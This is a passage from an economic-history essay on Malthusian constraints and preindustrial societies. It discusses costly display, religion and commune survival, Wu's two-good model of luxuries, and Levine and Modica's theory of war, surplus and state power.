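Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that display will protect what we value in the long run. First, much of the display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce by copying themselves. Second, better ways to prove one's qualities may become available. Banks already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as proof of wealth, and the strong chief could give an inspector one sack to certify his granary and keep the other 99. Third, some displays are not worth having for their own sake. Bostrom asks whether future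 signals will be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak, and he doubts that much would be lost if fashion or gang violence disappeared.

Display probably helped farmers more than it would help uploads, because farmers reproduced sexually and could seldom hire someone to verify their qualities. But Bostrom's point about toads also applies to farmers. If rivals are impressed by how much wealth a display uses up, burning blankets works as well as building a chapel. The theory therefore doesn't explain why people would choose one over the other, and something else must decide, such as what they already find beautiful or holy.

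### Religion as proof of commitment

Religious practice is a different kind of signal. Any healthy person can fast, and somebody who has lost their faith can still make a large donation, so these acts do not separate the strong from the weak. *Religious signaling and prosociality* (Northover, Quillien and colleagues, 2024) explains how they might separate committed members from the rest. A person who expects a god to reward them will think a long fast worthwhile, and one who only wants the benefits of membership may not. Committed members then know whom they can trust. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* reports that committed members see greater benefits in taking part, especially supernatural ones, although they estimate the cost as high.

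In a Malthusian society, the important question is whether the trust that religion builds makes up for sacrifices such as fasting. If a household gives up a tenth of its income for its religion, it breaks even when help from fellow believers adds about 11% to what is left. *Religious parents receive more alloparental aid in rural Bangladesh* describes how devout men and women get more help with childcare from their religious networks, which is the kind of support that would let them raise more children. But the village as a whole gains only if people who worship together also work together better. If neighbours merely shift their help from less devout families to more devout ones, the village gains nothing and still loses what it spends on worship.

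Northover and colleagues find that people often see religious practitioners as especially trustworthy and may be readier to help them. The evidence so far is mixed, so it is unclear whether practitioners really are more trustworthy.

Communes are a more direct test, because they fail if their members do not cooperate. They depend on shared labour, but each member can gain by leaving the work to others. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) uses historical data on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, including the restrictions and rituals that each imposed on its members. Among the religious communes, those that demanded more of their members lasted longer.

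An earlier study by Stephan and Stephan of 143 American communes between 1776 and 1900 found that 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with only 17% of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, about 4.5% of religious communes and 16% of secular ones closed each year. This difference would easily outweigh the slower population growth caused by worship, since in the Malthusian model a habit that takes a tenth of income slows growth by only about 0.1% a year. Ordinary villages dissolved far less often, so they had less to gain from worship.

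The link between strictness and survival may also run the other way. A commune whose members are already devoted can demand more of them, and one that lasts for decades has time to accumulate rules.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, think religion itself does little to help communes survive. They followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000, during which 85 disbanded. At first they found the usual pattern, with 86% of the religious communes surviving compared with 78% of the others. But larger communes, older ones and those that owned their land also survived more often. Once they allowed for these and several other differences, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Nor did a joining fee, compulsory sharing of income or a rural location, all of which might be expected to put off the uncommitted.

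This is a reason to be cautious about the older comparisons, but it does not overturn them. The full analysis covered only 233 communes, and its estimate for religion is still positive, at about one and a half times the odds of survival, but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Controlling for age may also hide part of religion's effect, since communes that religion has kept together will be older as a result. Bader and colleagues had no measure of how strict a commune's rituals were, which Sosis and Bressler thought was what mattered. Their source, a voluntary directory, also leaves out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest religious communities.

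Even if strict communes do last longer, their members may not multiply. The Hutterites have had very large families, while the Shakers, another strict American sect, were celibate and depended on converts. Both could count as successes in a study of how long communes last, but only the Hutterites could spread their way of life by having more children than their neighbours. Medieval monasteries, like the Shakers, depended on recruits, so they could last for centuries only because other people kept having children.

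### Whether shelter from competition helps

Millidge thinks slack contributed nothing to human values. When competition relaxes, he says, a population drifts, and because most changes to something that works well make it worse, drift mostly produces strange things that nobody values. Alexander, by contrast, argues in *Studies On Slack* that some shelter from competition can eventually make a population stronger. He gives the example of animals that can evolve an eye only by going through three useless steps first.

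Alexander does not think less competition is always better. Without any competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would never spread. His favourite historical case is classical Greece, where no city managed to conquer all the others and the cities had enough slack to develop philosophy and science. Macedonia eventually emerged from that world and conquered much of the rest. He calls this "total ungrounded amateur historical speculation". A more recent example is Bell Labs, which invented the transistor while its parent company had a monopoly and could afford to wait for research to pay.

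A group's rules can shelter its members from competition when luck does not, as academic tenure does. But selection among groups can have unpleasant results. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists destroyed any group of insects that grew too numerous, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, the insects evolved to eat each other's young.

Alexander and Millidge disagree less than they seem to. In Alexander's example, the first part of the eye appears by chance, and Millidge is right that most such accidents will be useless. Protection from competition helps only if competition later selects the rare improvement. One of Millidge's readers agreed that slack does not reliably produce anything good, but thought the same was true of competition.

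Neither account describes very well what people do with a good harvest. Inherited tastes may drift if nothing selects for them, but that takes many generations. A labourer whose wages have doubled eats more meat, drinks with his friends and perhaps gives something to the church, because he already wanted to do these things. So even if Millidge is right that competition created all our values, slack could still have let people act on them more often. A reader of Alexander's essay argued similarly that tenured researchers who love their subject will use their freedom to do better research, and the rest will play video games. The video games are a waste for Alexander's purposes, but they are slack in the strict sense because they help nobody to compete.

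### Survival without slack

Valued things can therefore survive competition even where there is no slack. The strong chief and his guests may value the feast deeply, but without it he would end the year with 50 sacks instead of 70. His only slack is what he spends beyond the amount needed to keep his rivals away. Keeping them away takes just over 25 sacks, so nearly 5 of the 30 he spends are slack.

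Which of the sacks were slack hardly matters to the guests, but it matters more when circumstances change. If rivals could judge a chief's strength by a method that used less food, a chief who feasted only to deter them would stop, and one who kept feasting for pleasure would fall behind those who stopped. Millidge's argument is somewhat reassuring about the past, since it suggests that ordinary people near subsistence could have had friendship, music and worship without any protection from competition. It is less reassuring about any future in which those things no longer give a competitive advantage.

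Temples and holidays alone do not show that a society had slack, because people may have used them to impress rivals or reassure neighbours. Better evidence would be what people did when nobody who mattered to them was watching, such as praying alone or carving stone too high to be seen from the ground. If people regularly spent much time or money on such things, display could not easily explain it, although a mason who believed that God could see the carving might have made it to impress God.

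## The view that luxuries escape the Malthusian limit

A larger supply of art and comforts, unlike a larger supply of food, does not make the population grow, so these luxuries may not have needed protection from population growth.

Wu works out what follows from this difference in his full model and in a simpler joint version, *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018). Both models have two goods: bread, which people need to survive and raise children, and flowers (circuses in the joint paper), which only make life better. Circuses are "pure entertainment" in an early abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014). In the long run, population growth holds bread per person at a fixed level but doesn't limit flowers per person.

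### Bread and flowers

Few real goods are purely one or the other, so Wu ranks them by what he calls luxuriousness:

luxuriousness = marginal utility / marginal effect on population growth

This is the extra satisfaction people get from a little more of a good, divided by the extra population growth it causes. Suppose a shilling's worth of potatoes adds 3 units of satisfaction and 0.03 percentage points of yearly population growth, while a shilling's worth of beef adds 4 units and 0.01 points. Potatoes score 100 and beef 400, so beef is a luxury compared with potatoes, though it may be a subsistence good compared with diamonds.

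The one-good theory amounts to assuming that all goods have the same score. Anything that made people better off would then also make them multiply, and no change in the mix of goods could improve life for a population of constant size.

The two-good model needs only a little more algebra than the one-good model. Let x be the bread and f the flowers that each person consumes. Utility, or satisfaction, is

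U = x^(1−β) · f^β

where β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures the taste for luxury. With this formula, people always put a share β of their land and labour into flowers and the rest into bread. Let A stand for productivity in bread and B for productivity in flowers. L is still land, H is population, and γ describes how output responds to labour. Each person then has

x = (1−β) · A(L/H)^(1−γ)

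f = β · B(L/H)^(1−γ)

Only bread affects population growth, which is n = δ ln(x/x̄). Here x̄ is the amount of bread per person at which population stays constant. Population therefore settles where x = x̄, and solving for H gives

H = L((1−β)A/x̄)^(1/(1−γ))

B does not appear in this formula, so progress in growing flowers never changes the size of the population. To find how many flowers each person ends up with, divide f by x. The land terms cancel and leave f/x = (B/A) · β/(1−β). Substituting x̄ for x, and the matching value for f, into the utility function gives

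U = x̄ (B/A)^β (β/(1−β))^β

In the one-good model, long-run living standards depend only on x̄, which is why plague and late marriage could raise them. In the model with luxuries, they also depend on how productive people are at making luxuries compared with necessities, and on how much people want luxuries.

This example sets β = γ = 0.5 and uses units in which everyone starts with one loaf and one flower. The table gives the outcome once population has adjusted.

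| What changes | Population | Bread per person | Flowers per person | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B doubles | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| A doubles | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Both double | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Doubling B makes everyone about 41% better off permanently. Doubling A has the same effect at first, because everyone has twice as much bread, but then the population grows. Once it has doubled, people are no better off than before the improvement, and it keeps growing until four times as many people share the land. Each person then has the original ration of bread but only half as many flowers, and utility is 29% lower than at the start. If A and B both double, the population grows and people live exactly as their ancestors did, as in the one-good model.

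Wu uses this result to explain why the first farmers had less leisure and worse diets than the foragers before them, since farming raised A much more than B. He thinks Rome was rich because its courts and markets helped manufacturing more than agriculture, which raised B relative to A.

Whether better farming causes a loss depends on the model. Sharp and colleagues also use a model with two sectors, agriculture and industry, but in theirs progress in agriculture leaves subsistence income unchanged.

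### Who pays for a free luxury

Now suppose that technology stays the same but people come to want more flowers, so that β rises from 0.5 to 0.6. At first, everyone has a fifth less bread, and deaths exceed births. Population falls by 36%, which leaves enough land per person to bring bread consumption back to its old level. Each person then has 50% more flowers than before.

Wu calls this the free luxury theorem. If a society is at a stable equilibrium, a stronger taste for luxury always raises its living standards in the long run. He also proves that, of two otherwise identical societies, the one with the stronger taste for luxury is better off as long as bread is not a Giffen good. A Giffen good is a staple that people buy more of when its price rises because they can no longer afford anything better.

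The survivors lose nothing by the luxury, but others do: in Wu's words, "those who would have been born and those who would not have died". How grim this is depends on which of Malthus's checks is at work. Couples may respond to more expensive bread by marrying later and having fewer children. But if DeLong is right that the check was overwhelmingly the positive one, more children die. These extra deaths stop once population has fallen enough to bring bread per person back to x̄, which returns birth and death rates to their old levels. After that, the remaining loss is that fewer people exist.

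With γ = 0.5, the formula for H implies that a society that puts 5% of its land and labour into buildings it could do without ends up with about 10% fewer people. This is a rough upper limit on how much building could have reduced medieval Europe's population, since Prak's 5% covers building of every kind.

A more serious difficulty is that a family gives up food for its luxuries, even though society as a whole does not. A family that grows no flowers has more bread than its neighbours, so unless something prevents it, thrifty families will eventually replace the others.

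Wu answers that flowers attract mates. A family that ignores the fashion eats better, but its children are less attractive on the marriage market. Like the peacock's tail, flowers help an individual leave more descendants but do not increase the population as a whole.

This explains how flowers could survive, but it makes the 41% gain harder to believe. If a suitor needs more flowers than his rivals, doubling everyone's flowers leaves him no better off. If people enjoy flowers for their own sake, doubling them does improve life, but then nothing stops families who don't care for flowers from displacing those who do. The theorem works best for things that people enjoy in themselves and that also help them marry, such as music or fine clothes. Spending on these is not strictly slack, since it helps people reproduce, but it could still make life in a poor society much better.

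### Evidence from wages, prices and crops

If population growth limits food but not luxuries, what a labourer can buy should vary less between countries for food than for other goods. Wu checks this against wages that Broadberry and Gupta (2006) compiled for *The early modern great divergence*. The grain wage is the amount of grain a day's pay would buy. The silver wage is the same pay in grams of silver, a rough measure of what it would buy in traded goods. These are the figures for 1750–99.

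| Region | Grain wage (kg per day) | Silver wage (g per day) | Silver wage ÷ grain wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England | 7.0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| Antwerp | 9.6 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Vienna | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| India | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Yangzi delta, China | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The last column is the price of a kilogram of grain in silver. If traded goods cost about the same amount of silver everywhere, a high figure means that traded goods were cheap compared with grain, which corresponds to a high B/A in the model. Labourers in southern England and Vienna could buy the same amount of grain, but the English labourer earned nearly three times as much silver. With β at 0.5, that would make him about two-thirds better off.

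Broadberry and Gupta argue that north-western Europe's high silver wages reflected high productivity in tradable goods. They reject the explanation that the wages were high merely because silver was plentiful and prices were high.

Wu uses the figures to dispute an argument by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz. Pomeranz argued that the Yangzi delta was as developed as north-western Europe until the end of the eighteenth century, because wages in both regions bought a similar number of calories. Wu thinks this similarity shows very little, since population growth would keep calories per person about the same in rich and poor countries.

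The table supports only part of this. Grain wages differed widely. Antwerp's was about four times India's, and a labourer in the Yangzi delta earned less than half as much grain as one in southern England. The model can allow for this, because x̄ may differ between countries with their diseases and marriage customs, but the more x̄ varies, the weaker the comparison is as a test of the model. Still, England and Vienna show that grain wages alone can be a poor guide to how well people lived.

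A more direct test is to look at which goods made population grow. In an earlier paper on England in the three centuries before 1800, Wu measured how much of particular kinds of goods wages could buy and compared this with birth and death rates. Population growth barely changed when meat and other pasture goods became more affordable. It rose a great deal when crops did, but almost all of this effect came from barley and oats, the staples of the poor, and little came from wheat.

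Barley and oats made up only about 10% of the English economy. If the other nine-tenths had no effect on population, β would be close to 0.9, and doubling productivity in luxuries would raise utility by 87%. This is probably too much to conclude from price movements. The prices of different grains tend to move together after good and bad harvests, so their effects are hard to separate. Two centuries of cheap wheat might also well allow more children to survive, even if a single cheap year did not.

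New crops offer a third kind of evidence, because some spread mainly as staple foods and others mainly as treats. Nunn and Qian, cited by Wu, estimate that potatoes account for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. Chen and Kung attribute 18% of China's population growth between 1776 and 1910 to maize, but find that maize had no significant effect on economic growth. In Ireland, the potato supported rapid population growth that left people extremely poor even before the famine of 1845.

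Hersh and Voth (2011), in *Sweet Diversity*, estimate that by 1800 the average English person would have given up at least 10% of their income just to keep tea and sugar. Wu uses a figure of at least 16% from an earlier draft that also counts coffee. In a later version of the paper, Hersh and Voth argue that traditional wage indices missed this gain because it came from new goods.

This contrast is suggestive, but several facts complicate it. Sugar, though a luxury, is full of calories. Enslaved workers on Caribbean plantations grew much of it, and the many who died doing so do not appear in English statistics. The new goods also reached ordinary households only in the last century or two before industrialisation, so they provide little evidence about life in 1000 BC.

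It is also unclear how much of their resources ordinary people could devote to luxuries. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Clark argues that food, shelter and clothing made up the bulk of consumption in every society before 1800, so the buying power of unskilled wages is a good measure of how most people lived. If luxuries took a tenth of their resources, β would be 0.1 and doubling B would raise utility by only 7%.

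But luxury in Wu's sense includes a good deal of food and clothing. A family that eats wheat bread instead of porridge, or wears good wool, is spending on luxury if these things add more to its comfort than to the number of its surviving children. So Clark could be right about what people bought, and β could still be large. Whether it was depends on how much improvements in food, clothes and housing helped children survive, and the English price evidence is too weak to settle this.

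The model also ignores differences between people. Wu cites Hoffman and colleagues, who found that luxuries became cheaper relative to staple foods in Europe between 1500 and 1800. Since the rich spent a larger share of their income on luxuries, they gained more, and real inequality rose. Progress in producing luxuries may therefore have benefited landlords much more than labourers.

### The puzzle of balanced growth

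The two-good model makes it harder to understand why living standards stayed low for so long. In the long run, utility grows at the rate

gU = β(gB − gA)

where gA and gB are the growth rates of productivity in bread and flowers. Living standards stand still only if the two rates are equal. If flowers improve even slightly faster than bread, life gets steadily better, however strictly population growth limits the supply of food.

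If people in 1750 lived no better than people ten thousand years earlier, B must have matched the thirtyfold rise in A, which would be a remarkable coincidence. In Wu's simulation, bread productivity grows by 0.05% a year and flower productivity by 0.1%, and average utility rises about tenfold in ten thousand years. He points out that the two kinds of productivity have not kept pace with each other since the Industrial Revolution. Population has grown about sixfold in that time and world output about 150-fold.

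He also expects luxuries to improve faster than necessities, partly because soil and climate limit a weaver less than a farmer. A craftsman can also keep a new technique secret and profit from it, while a farmer who finds a better crop gains little when it spreads. Manufacturing also allows more division of labour, as Adam Smith observed.

Manufacturing also usually needs less land, so population growth holds it back less. The model leaves this out by using the same γ for both goods. If γ is instead 0.5 for bread and 0.8 for flowers, flower productivity has to grow only two-fifths as fast as bread productivity to keep flowers per person constant. If the two grow equally fast, living standards rise.

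These are good reasons to expect faster progress in luxuries, but nobody knows how quickly people actually got better at making jewellery or music in the Bronze Age. If such progress was slow, the puzzle is smaller, although it would still be odd for two rates to match so closely for so long.

Wu considers and rejects several explanations. People might have adapted genetically to live on what had once been luxuries, as northern Europeans came to digest milk, but this is slow and cannot happen with manufactured goods. Two sectors always end up growing at the same rate under certain mathematical conditions, but he sees no reason to think that bread and flowers meet them. Finally, people may value some luxuries, such as diamonds, only for their rarity, and lose interest when everybody has them. Wu replies that this might explain why wealth did not make people happier, but not why they went on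 lacking material goods. This reply is awkward for Wu, who argues that luxuries survive because people use them to outdo their rivals.

The two papers then give different answers. Dutta and colleagues doubt that living standards stagnated. They argue that newer estimates of historical incomes vary much more across time and place than the older figures that led economists to assume stagnation. In the early abstract that Equitable Growth reprinted, they add that the belief in flat growth rests largely on records of food production, where their model predicts no improvement. They also say that Malthus conceded in later work that progress could bring comforts to rich and poor alike.

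Some of the newer evidence supports them. Wu cites estimates that output per person doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and nearly tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, trace north-western Europe's growth after 1700 to a process that began in the fourteenth century. They find a downward trend in the Yangzi delta over the same period.

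But growth like this cannot have been normal. A doubling in 430 years is about 0.16% a year, and ten thousand years at that rate would make people some ten million times richer. So either growth was absent for most of history, or later losses wiped it out. Large losses certainly occurred. According to Wu, even his co-authors on the joint paper agree that European output per person did not recover from the fall of Rome until perhaps the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The newer estimates show that living standards could rise for centuries at a time, but they do not explain why the gains failed to accumulate.

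In his own paper, Wu accepts the stagnation but argues that luxuries were held back by a different cause, the tendency of peoples rich in subsistence goods to migrate into or conquer places rich in luxuries. He thinks the truth lies between the two papers, and suggests reconciling them by distinguishing universal luxuries, which everybody wants, from provincial ones, which only people of a particular culture want. Foreigners might move to a country for its comfortable houses, but few would move for the rituals of a religion they did not share. Migration would therefore limit universal luxuries but not provincial ones, which would explain how societies with similarly poor diets and housing came to have such different cultures.

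On this account, temples and rituals were among the luxuries most likely to last, but they still reduced the population. With γ = 0.5, a kingdom that puts a tenth of its land and labour into temples ends up with about a fifth fewer people than a neighbour that builds none. The temples may not attract the neighbour's peasants, but the kingdom has fewer men to fight if the neighbour invades.

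## The view that rivalry between societies decides how the surplus is used

According to two theories, migration and war decided how preindustrial societies used what they produced beyond subsistence. A kingdom that put a tenth of its land and labour into temples, for example, might face migrants or soldiers from neighbours that built none. Wu thinks that migration spread ways of producing food and gradually reduced luxuries. The economists Levine and Modica (2013), in *Anti-Malthus*, put more weight on war, which they think favoured societies that had a large surplus and spent it on power. Both are theories of group selection, in which practices spread because the societies that have them grow, send out migrants or conquer more than others.

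### How migration could wear away luxuries

Imagine a region of identical villages whose people live on bread and flowers, as in Wu's two-good model. One village finds a better way to grow flowers. Life there is now more pleasant, so people move in until it is no better than anywhere else. By then the newcomers have crowded the land, and each villager has too little bread for births to keep up with deaths, so only further immigration keeps the village's population from falling.

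The newcomers bring their own habits, including a worse way of growing flowers. When a village instead gets better at producing bread, its population grows, each person has fewer flowers, and some people leave, taking their farming methods with them. Migration therefore spreads better ways of producing bread, but it dilutes better ways of growing flowers, which stay in the village that developed them.

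Tastes follow the same pattern. If the girls of one village start to demand more flowers from their suitors, its population shrinks until there is enough land per person to attract outsiders, who care less about flowers.

To see how strong the effect is, let D be the logarithm of the village's lead in growing flowers relative to bread, so that D = 0.1 is a lead of about 10%. As before, β is the taste for luxury and δ the strength of the demographic response. People stop moving in when bread per person has fallen by βD (again in logarithms), which cancels the advantage in flowers. Deaths then exceed births by βδD a year, and immigrants replace the missing people. Since the immigrants' own technique lags by D, they reduce the village's lead by

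βδD × D = βδD²

a year. Suppose the village's flower-growing tends to improve by g a year while everyone else's techniques stand still. The lead then grows until the two effects balance, at D = √(g/βδ). With β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and g = 0.05% a year, the village ends up about 10% ahead of its neighbours and stays there.

Wu then lets two villages influence each other. Bread-growing improves at the same steady rate in both. Flower-growing improves faster by g on average, but with random variation of σ (sigma) a year, so one village is usually ahead. Migration holds the leader back by βδD² a year, and the average of the two villages by half as much. Wu shows that D² averages k(σ²/βδ)^(2/3) in the long run, where k is about 0.78. Multiplying this by βδ/2 gives the average drag on luxuries, so living standards keep rising only if

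g > (k/2)(βδ)^(1/3)(σ²)^(2/3)

With β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.39 × 0.368 × 0.00543, or about 0.08% a year. Wu estimates that necessities improved by 0.05% a year, so luxuries could have improved about two and a half times as fast without any lasting rise in living standards.

A δ of 0.1 is high. Wu's simulations use the equivalent of 0.02 a year, which he says matches English data. A value of 0.01 is closer to the slow adjustment that Bouscasse and colleagues found. The table varies δ and keeps Wu's other values.

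| δ per year | Advantage luxuries need for living standards to rise | Typical excess of deaths over births in the leading village |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.078% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 0.02 | 0.046% a year | 0.3% a year |
| 0.01 | 0.036% a year | 0.2% a year |

Making people's response ten times weaker only about halves the threshold, because the villages then drift further apart before migration pulls them together, so each migrant makes more difference. The threshold is more sensitive to σ, which measures how erratically crafts improve. Halving σ lowers the threshold by 60%. This is a problem because nobody has good figures for σ in the Bronze Age.

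### Towns that could not replace their dead

Wu's best evidence for these flows comes from towns. According to figures he takes from the historian Jan de Vries, the urban population of northern Europe grew by 0.32% a year between 1600 and 1650, although deaths in the towns exceeded births by 0.33% of their population a year. Migrants from the countryside must therefore have added 0.65% a year. The excess of deaths is about what the two-village model gives when δ is 0.02.

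Between 1800 and 1850, northern European towns grew much faster, and the gap between deaths and births in them widened. On the usual Malthusian view, faster growth should mean that life in the towns had improved, so births should have caught up with deaths. Wu argues that industry made the towns more attractive to newcomers, whose arrival in large numbers then worsened hygiene and safety at work. He also cites the 1881 census, in which most industrial counties in England and Wales had more residents than people born there, and most agricultural counties had fewer.

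So people did move from places that produced food to towns that produced other things, where they often died without replacing themselves. But crowding and dirty water would kill townspeople whether or not the town was rich in luxuries. An unusually high death rate leaves jobs vacant, and migrants will come to fill them.

The figures also don't measure dilution, which the theory depends on just as much. A farmer's son who became a goldsmith's apprentice in town learned the goldsmith's trade. If most migrants learned from their hosts this way, towns could take in country people for centuries and remain good at making luxuries.

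### A hundred regions, with and without conquest

Wu makes different assumptions about who learns from whom in a set of computer simulations. He divides an imaginary world into a hundred regions on a square grid and follows it decade by decade. Productivity again tends to grow twice as fast in luxuries as in necessities. Each decade some people move to a neighbouring region where life is better, but even if that region is twice as rich, only about 1% of people move there in a typical year.

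If migrants carry no techniques, living standards still rise tenfold, as they do without migration. Wu then assumes that newcomers' techniques displace the local ones in proportion to their numbers, even when the local ones are better. With this assumption, the upward trend disappears, and the richest region is never more than twice as rich as the poorest. The trend also disappears if people are ten times less willing to move. The displacement assumption fits conquest better than peaceful migration. Wu's example of a lost technique is the mortar that Romans used for baths and aqueducts, which Europeans relearned only in the early thirteenth century.

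When productivity in necessities starts growing faster partway through a simulation, productivity growth in luxuries speeds up by the same proportion, even though Wu has not changed the underlying tendency of luxuries to improve. This would help explain why productivity in the two sectors kept pace for so long.

In the version without conquest, people adopt a newcomer's technique only if it is better than their own. Techniques for producing food still have an advantage, because improving them leads a region to send out migrants, while improving luxuries does not. Living standards eventually level off here too, at a higher level, but only after about 20,000 years, roughly twice as long as farming has existed. Wu concludes that peaceful migration alone can suppress growth, but in this simulation living standards would have kept rising throughout the history of farming. His explanation for stagnation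 therefore depends heavily on conquest, or on migrants who keep their old ways.

The models also leave out trade between regions. If people can buy a neighbour's luxuries cheaply, they have less reason to move there, and Wu suggests that cheaper trade later helped the world escape stagnation. Printing may have helped too, since a technique could then spread without its users having to move.

Wu admits that his theory is in one sense "a tautology". He defines luxuries as goods that make individuals happier at the group's expense, so it follows almost automatically that competition between groups holds luxuries back. He regards this as a strength. But to test the theory, we would have to identify luxuries in some other way and then see whether they declined. For example, we could look for goods that did not increase population or military strength.

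### Free resources

Levine and Modica doubt that institutions usually spread through people moving to welcoming neighbours. They think invasion mattered more, and ask which societies it would favour.

Their answer is those with the most "free resources" turned to state power. Free resources are what remains of output after several deductions. The first is subsistence, by which they mean the physical requirements of surviving and reproducing. They also deduct whatever it takes to make people work, transfer payments, and anything that elites absorb. In Levine and Modica (2012), *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, an earlier version of the paper, the simplest case is

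free resources = Y(z) − zB

where z is population, Y(z) is total output and B is subsistence per person. Suppose, for example, that z people produce 20√z sacks of grain a year and each needs one sack.

| Population | Output | Output per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 1.3 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 0 |

Levine and Modica ask how farmers who would starve if they left their fields could defend themselves against well-fed neighbours. In the table, a society of four hundred people eats everything it grows, while a society of four lives very well but cannot field an army. The strongest society has a hundred people, who produce twice what they need.

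A society could hold its population at that level by making marriage difficult. Levine and Modica point out that many did, by requiring couples to own property before they married and by severely punishing unmarried mothers. They assume that neighbours will shun anyone who breaks such a rule, so it is in everyone's interest to obey. Many rules could persist this way, including rules that leave everyone poor, and war determines which ones last.

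Landlords can produce the same result without marriage rules. With competitive wages, population stops growing at a hundred workers, when each earns one sack and the landlords collect the other hundred sacks as rent. A society with landlords can therefore reach the largest surplus by accident, but the surplus makes the society strong only if the landlords spend it on soldiers.

The model does not imply that ordinary people get richer as technology improves. If the farmers in the table became twice as productive, the strongest society would have four times as many people, each still producing two sacks. Levine and Modica suspect that in reality land fills up faster than this, in which case better technology would eventually raise output per person. But the extra output would be available for war, and the farmers might get none of it.

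Workers could get more than subsistence if the extra made them more productive. Levine and Modica mention the roast beef that British workers ate in the nineteenth century, a luxury that also made them stronger. In their account, a society must also reward success to get any effort when work is hard to supervise. Where supervision is easy and punishment harsh, threats take fewer resources than rewards, and the result is a kind of slavery. A society that maximises its power may do without inventions that would benefit everyone if paying the inventors would leave less for the army.

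### Jewellery and swords

In this theory, a society is weaker against its rivals when its elites spend the surplus on themselves. Levine and Modica imagine people who can take their share of the surplus as swords or as jewellery, and who enjoy only the jewellery. A society whose rules make them choose swords will defeat one that lets them choose jewellery. A monarchy that squeezes its subjects to pay for wars should therefore last longer than one that squeezes them to pay for "large and beautiful palaces".

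But most monarchies had palaces, and rulers need a reason to spend on swords instead. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica 2013) offers a reason why officials would do so willingly. Officials prefer jewellery, but they need swords to collect the taxes that pay for it, and the same swords are useful in war.

The number of swords officials buy depends on what Levine and Modica call exclusivity, the freedom of officials to use force on taxpayers. Where courts and assemblies restrain officials completely, swords bring in no taxes, so officials have little reason to buy any. As the restraints weaken, swords bring in more tax and officials buy more of them. If the restraints are very weak, a few swords may be enough to collect all the taxes worth collecting, and officials spend the rest of the revenue on themselves. State power is therefore greatest when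 restraints are neither complete nor very weak. At that point taxes are usually higher than is best for the population as a whole, because officials take no account of the harm taxes do to producers.

The paper's simplest equations show how much jewellery this involves. Let t be the tax rate and suppose that producers respond to it by working less, so that output is 1 − t/m, where m is the tax rate at which they stop working altogether. Let q be the tax rate that one unit of swords can enforce. Officials choose t to maximise revenue minus the cost of swords:

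t(1 − t/m) − t/q

The best choice is t = (m/2)(1 − 1/q), which requires t/q units of swords. This number is largest when q = 2. The tax rate is then m/4, revenue is 3m/16 and the swords cost 2m/16. Officials in the most powerful state spend two-thirds of their revenue on swords and keep a third. (This assumes that they get nothing else from state power, such as a feeling of safety.)

In this version, the most powerful state has rich officials and a fair amount of luxury. A rival state that denied its own officials jewellery would not get more swords, because the officials would have no reason to collect the taxes. This makes the model more realistic than the simple choice between jewellery and swords, but harder to test, because a king's palace could be either a waste that weakens his state or the reward that makes him keep it strong.

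### Why some empires lasted

A state that wins wars gains more land and therefore more soldiers, so Levine and Modica expect one state to end up ruling everything within its natural borders. They call this a hegemony. Outside powers can prevent it if deserts, mountains or the sea protect them from being conquered.

In a small version of their model, two states compete for ten provinces, and at most one province changes hands at a time. The harsh state has officials who tax heavily and maintain a large army, while the mild state taxes less and has a smaller army. As long as both hold land, each is equally likely to lose a province. A state that rules all ten is more secure, and each unit of "resistance" makes it ten times less likely to lose one. Resistance rises with the state's own power and falls with the power of outsiders. The table gives the share of time the land spends in each condition.

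| Outside powers | Resistance (harsh, mild) | Harsh state rules all | Mild state rules all | Land divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2, 1 | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| Moderate | 1, 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Strong | 0, 0 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Mild government has its best chance when outsiders are strong, because the harsh state then gains little from its larger army. When outsiders are weak, the harsh state rules most of the time, and its advantage grows as luck matters less in war.

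The historical record broadly fits this. By Levine and Modica's count, a single state ruled China for 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, and ancient Egypt for 87% of 1,617 years. India and post-Roman Europe rarely had one ruler. Levine and Modica attribute the difference to the relative size of outside populations. Central Asia had about 5% as many people as India, and England about 8% as many as continental Europe, but Mongolia had less than half a percent as many as China. However, population is a poor measure of the threat from outsiders, because the Mongols conquered all of China anyway. Levine and Modica count the Mongol dynasty as one of the periods when a single state ruled China.

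In a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (Bisin and Federico, 2021), Levine and Modica extend the theory to siege warfare. They assume that military elites gain from conquest by taxing the conquered, but that commercial elites gain nothing from it. Societies dominated by merchants therefore seldom attack, but they defend themselves fiercely because a conqueror would tax them heavily. Strong walls make fierce defense less important. Levine and Modica therefore predict a single harsh state where outsiders are weak, several harsh states where outsiders and walls are both strong, and several milder states where outsiders are strong and walls are weak.

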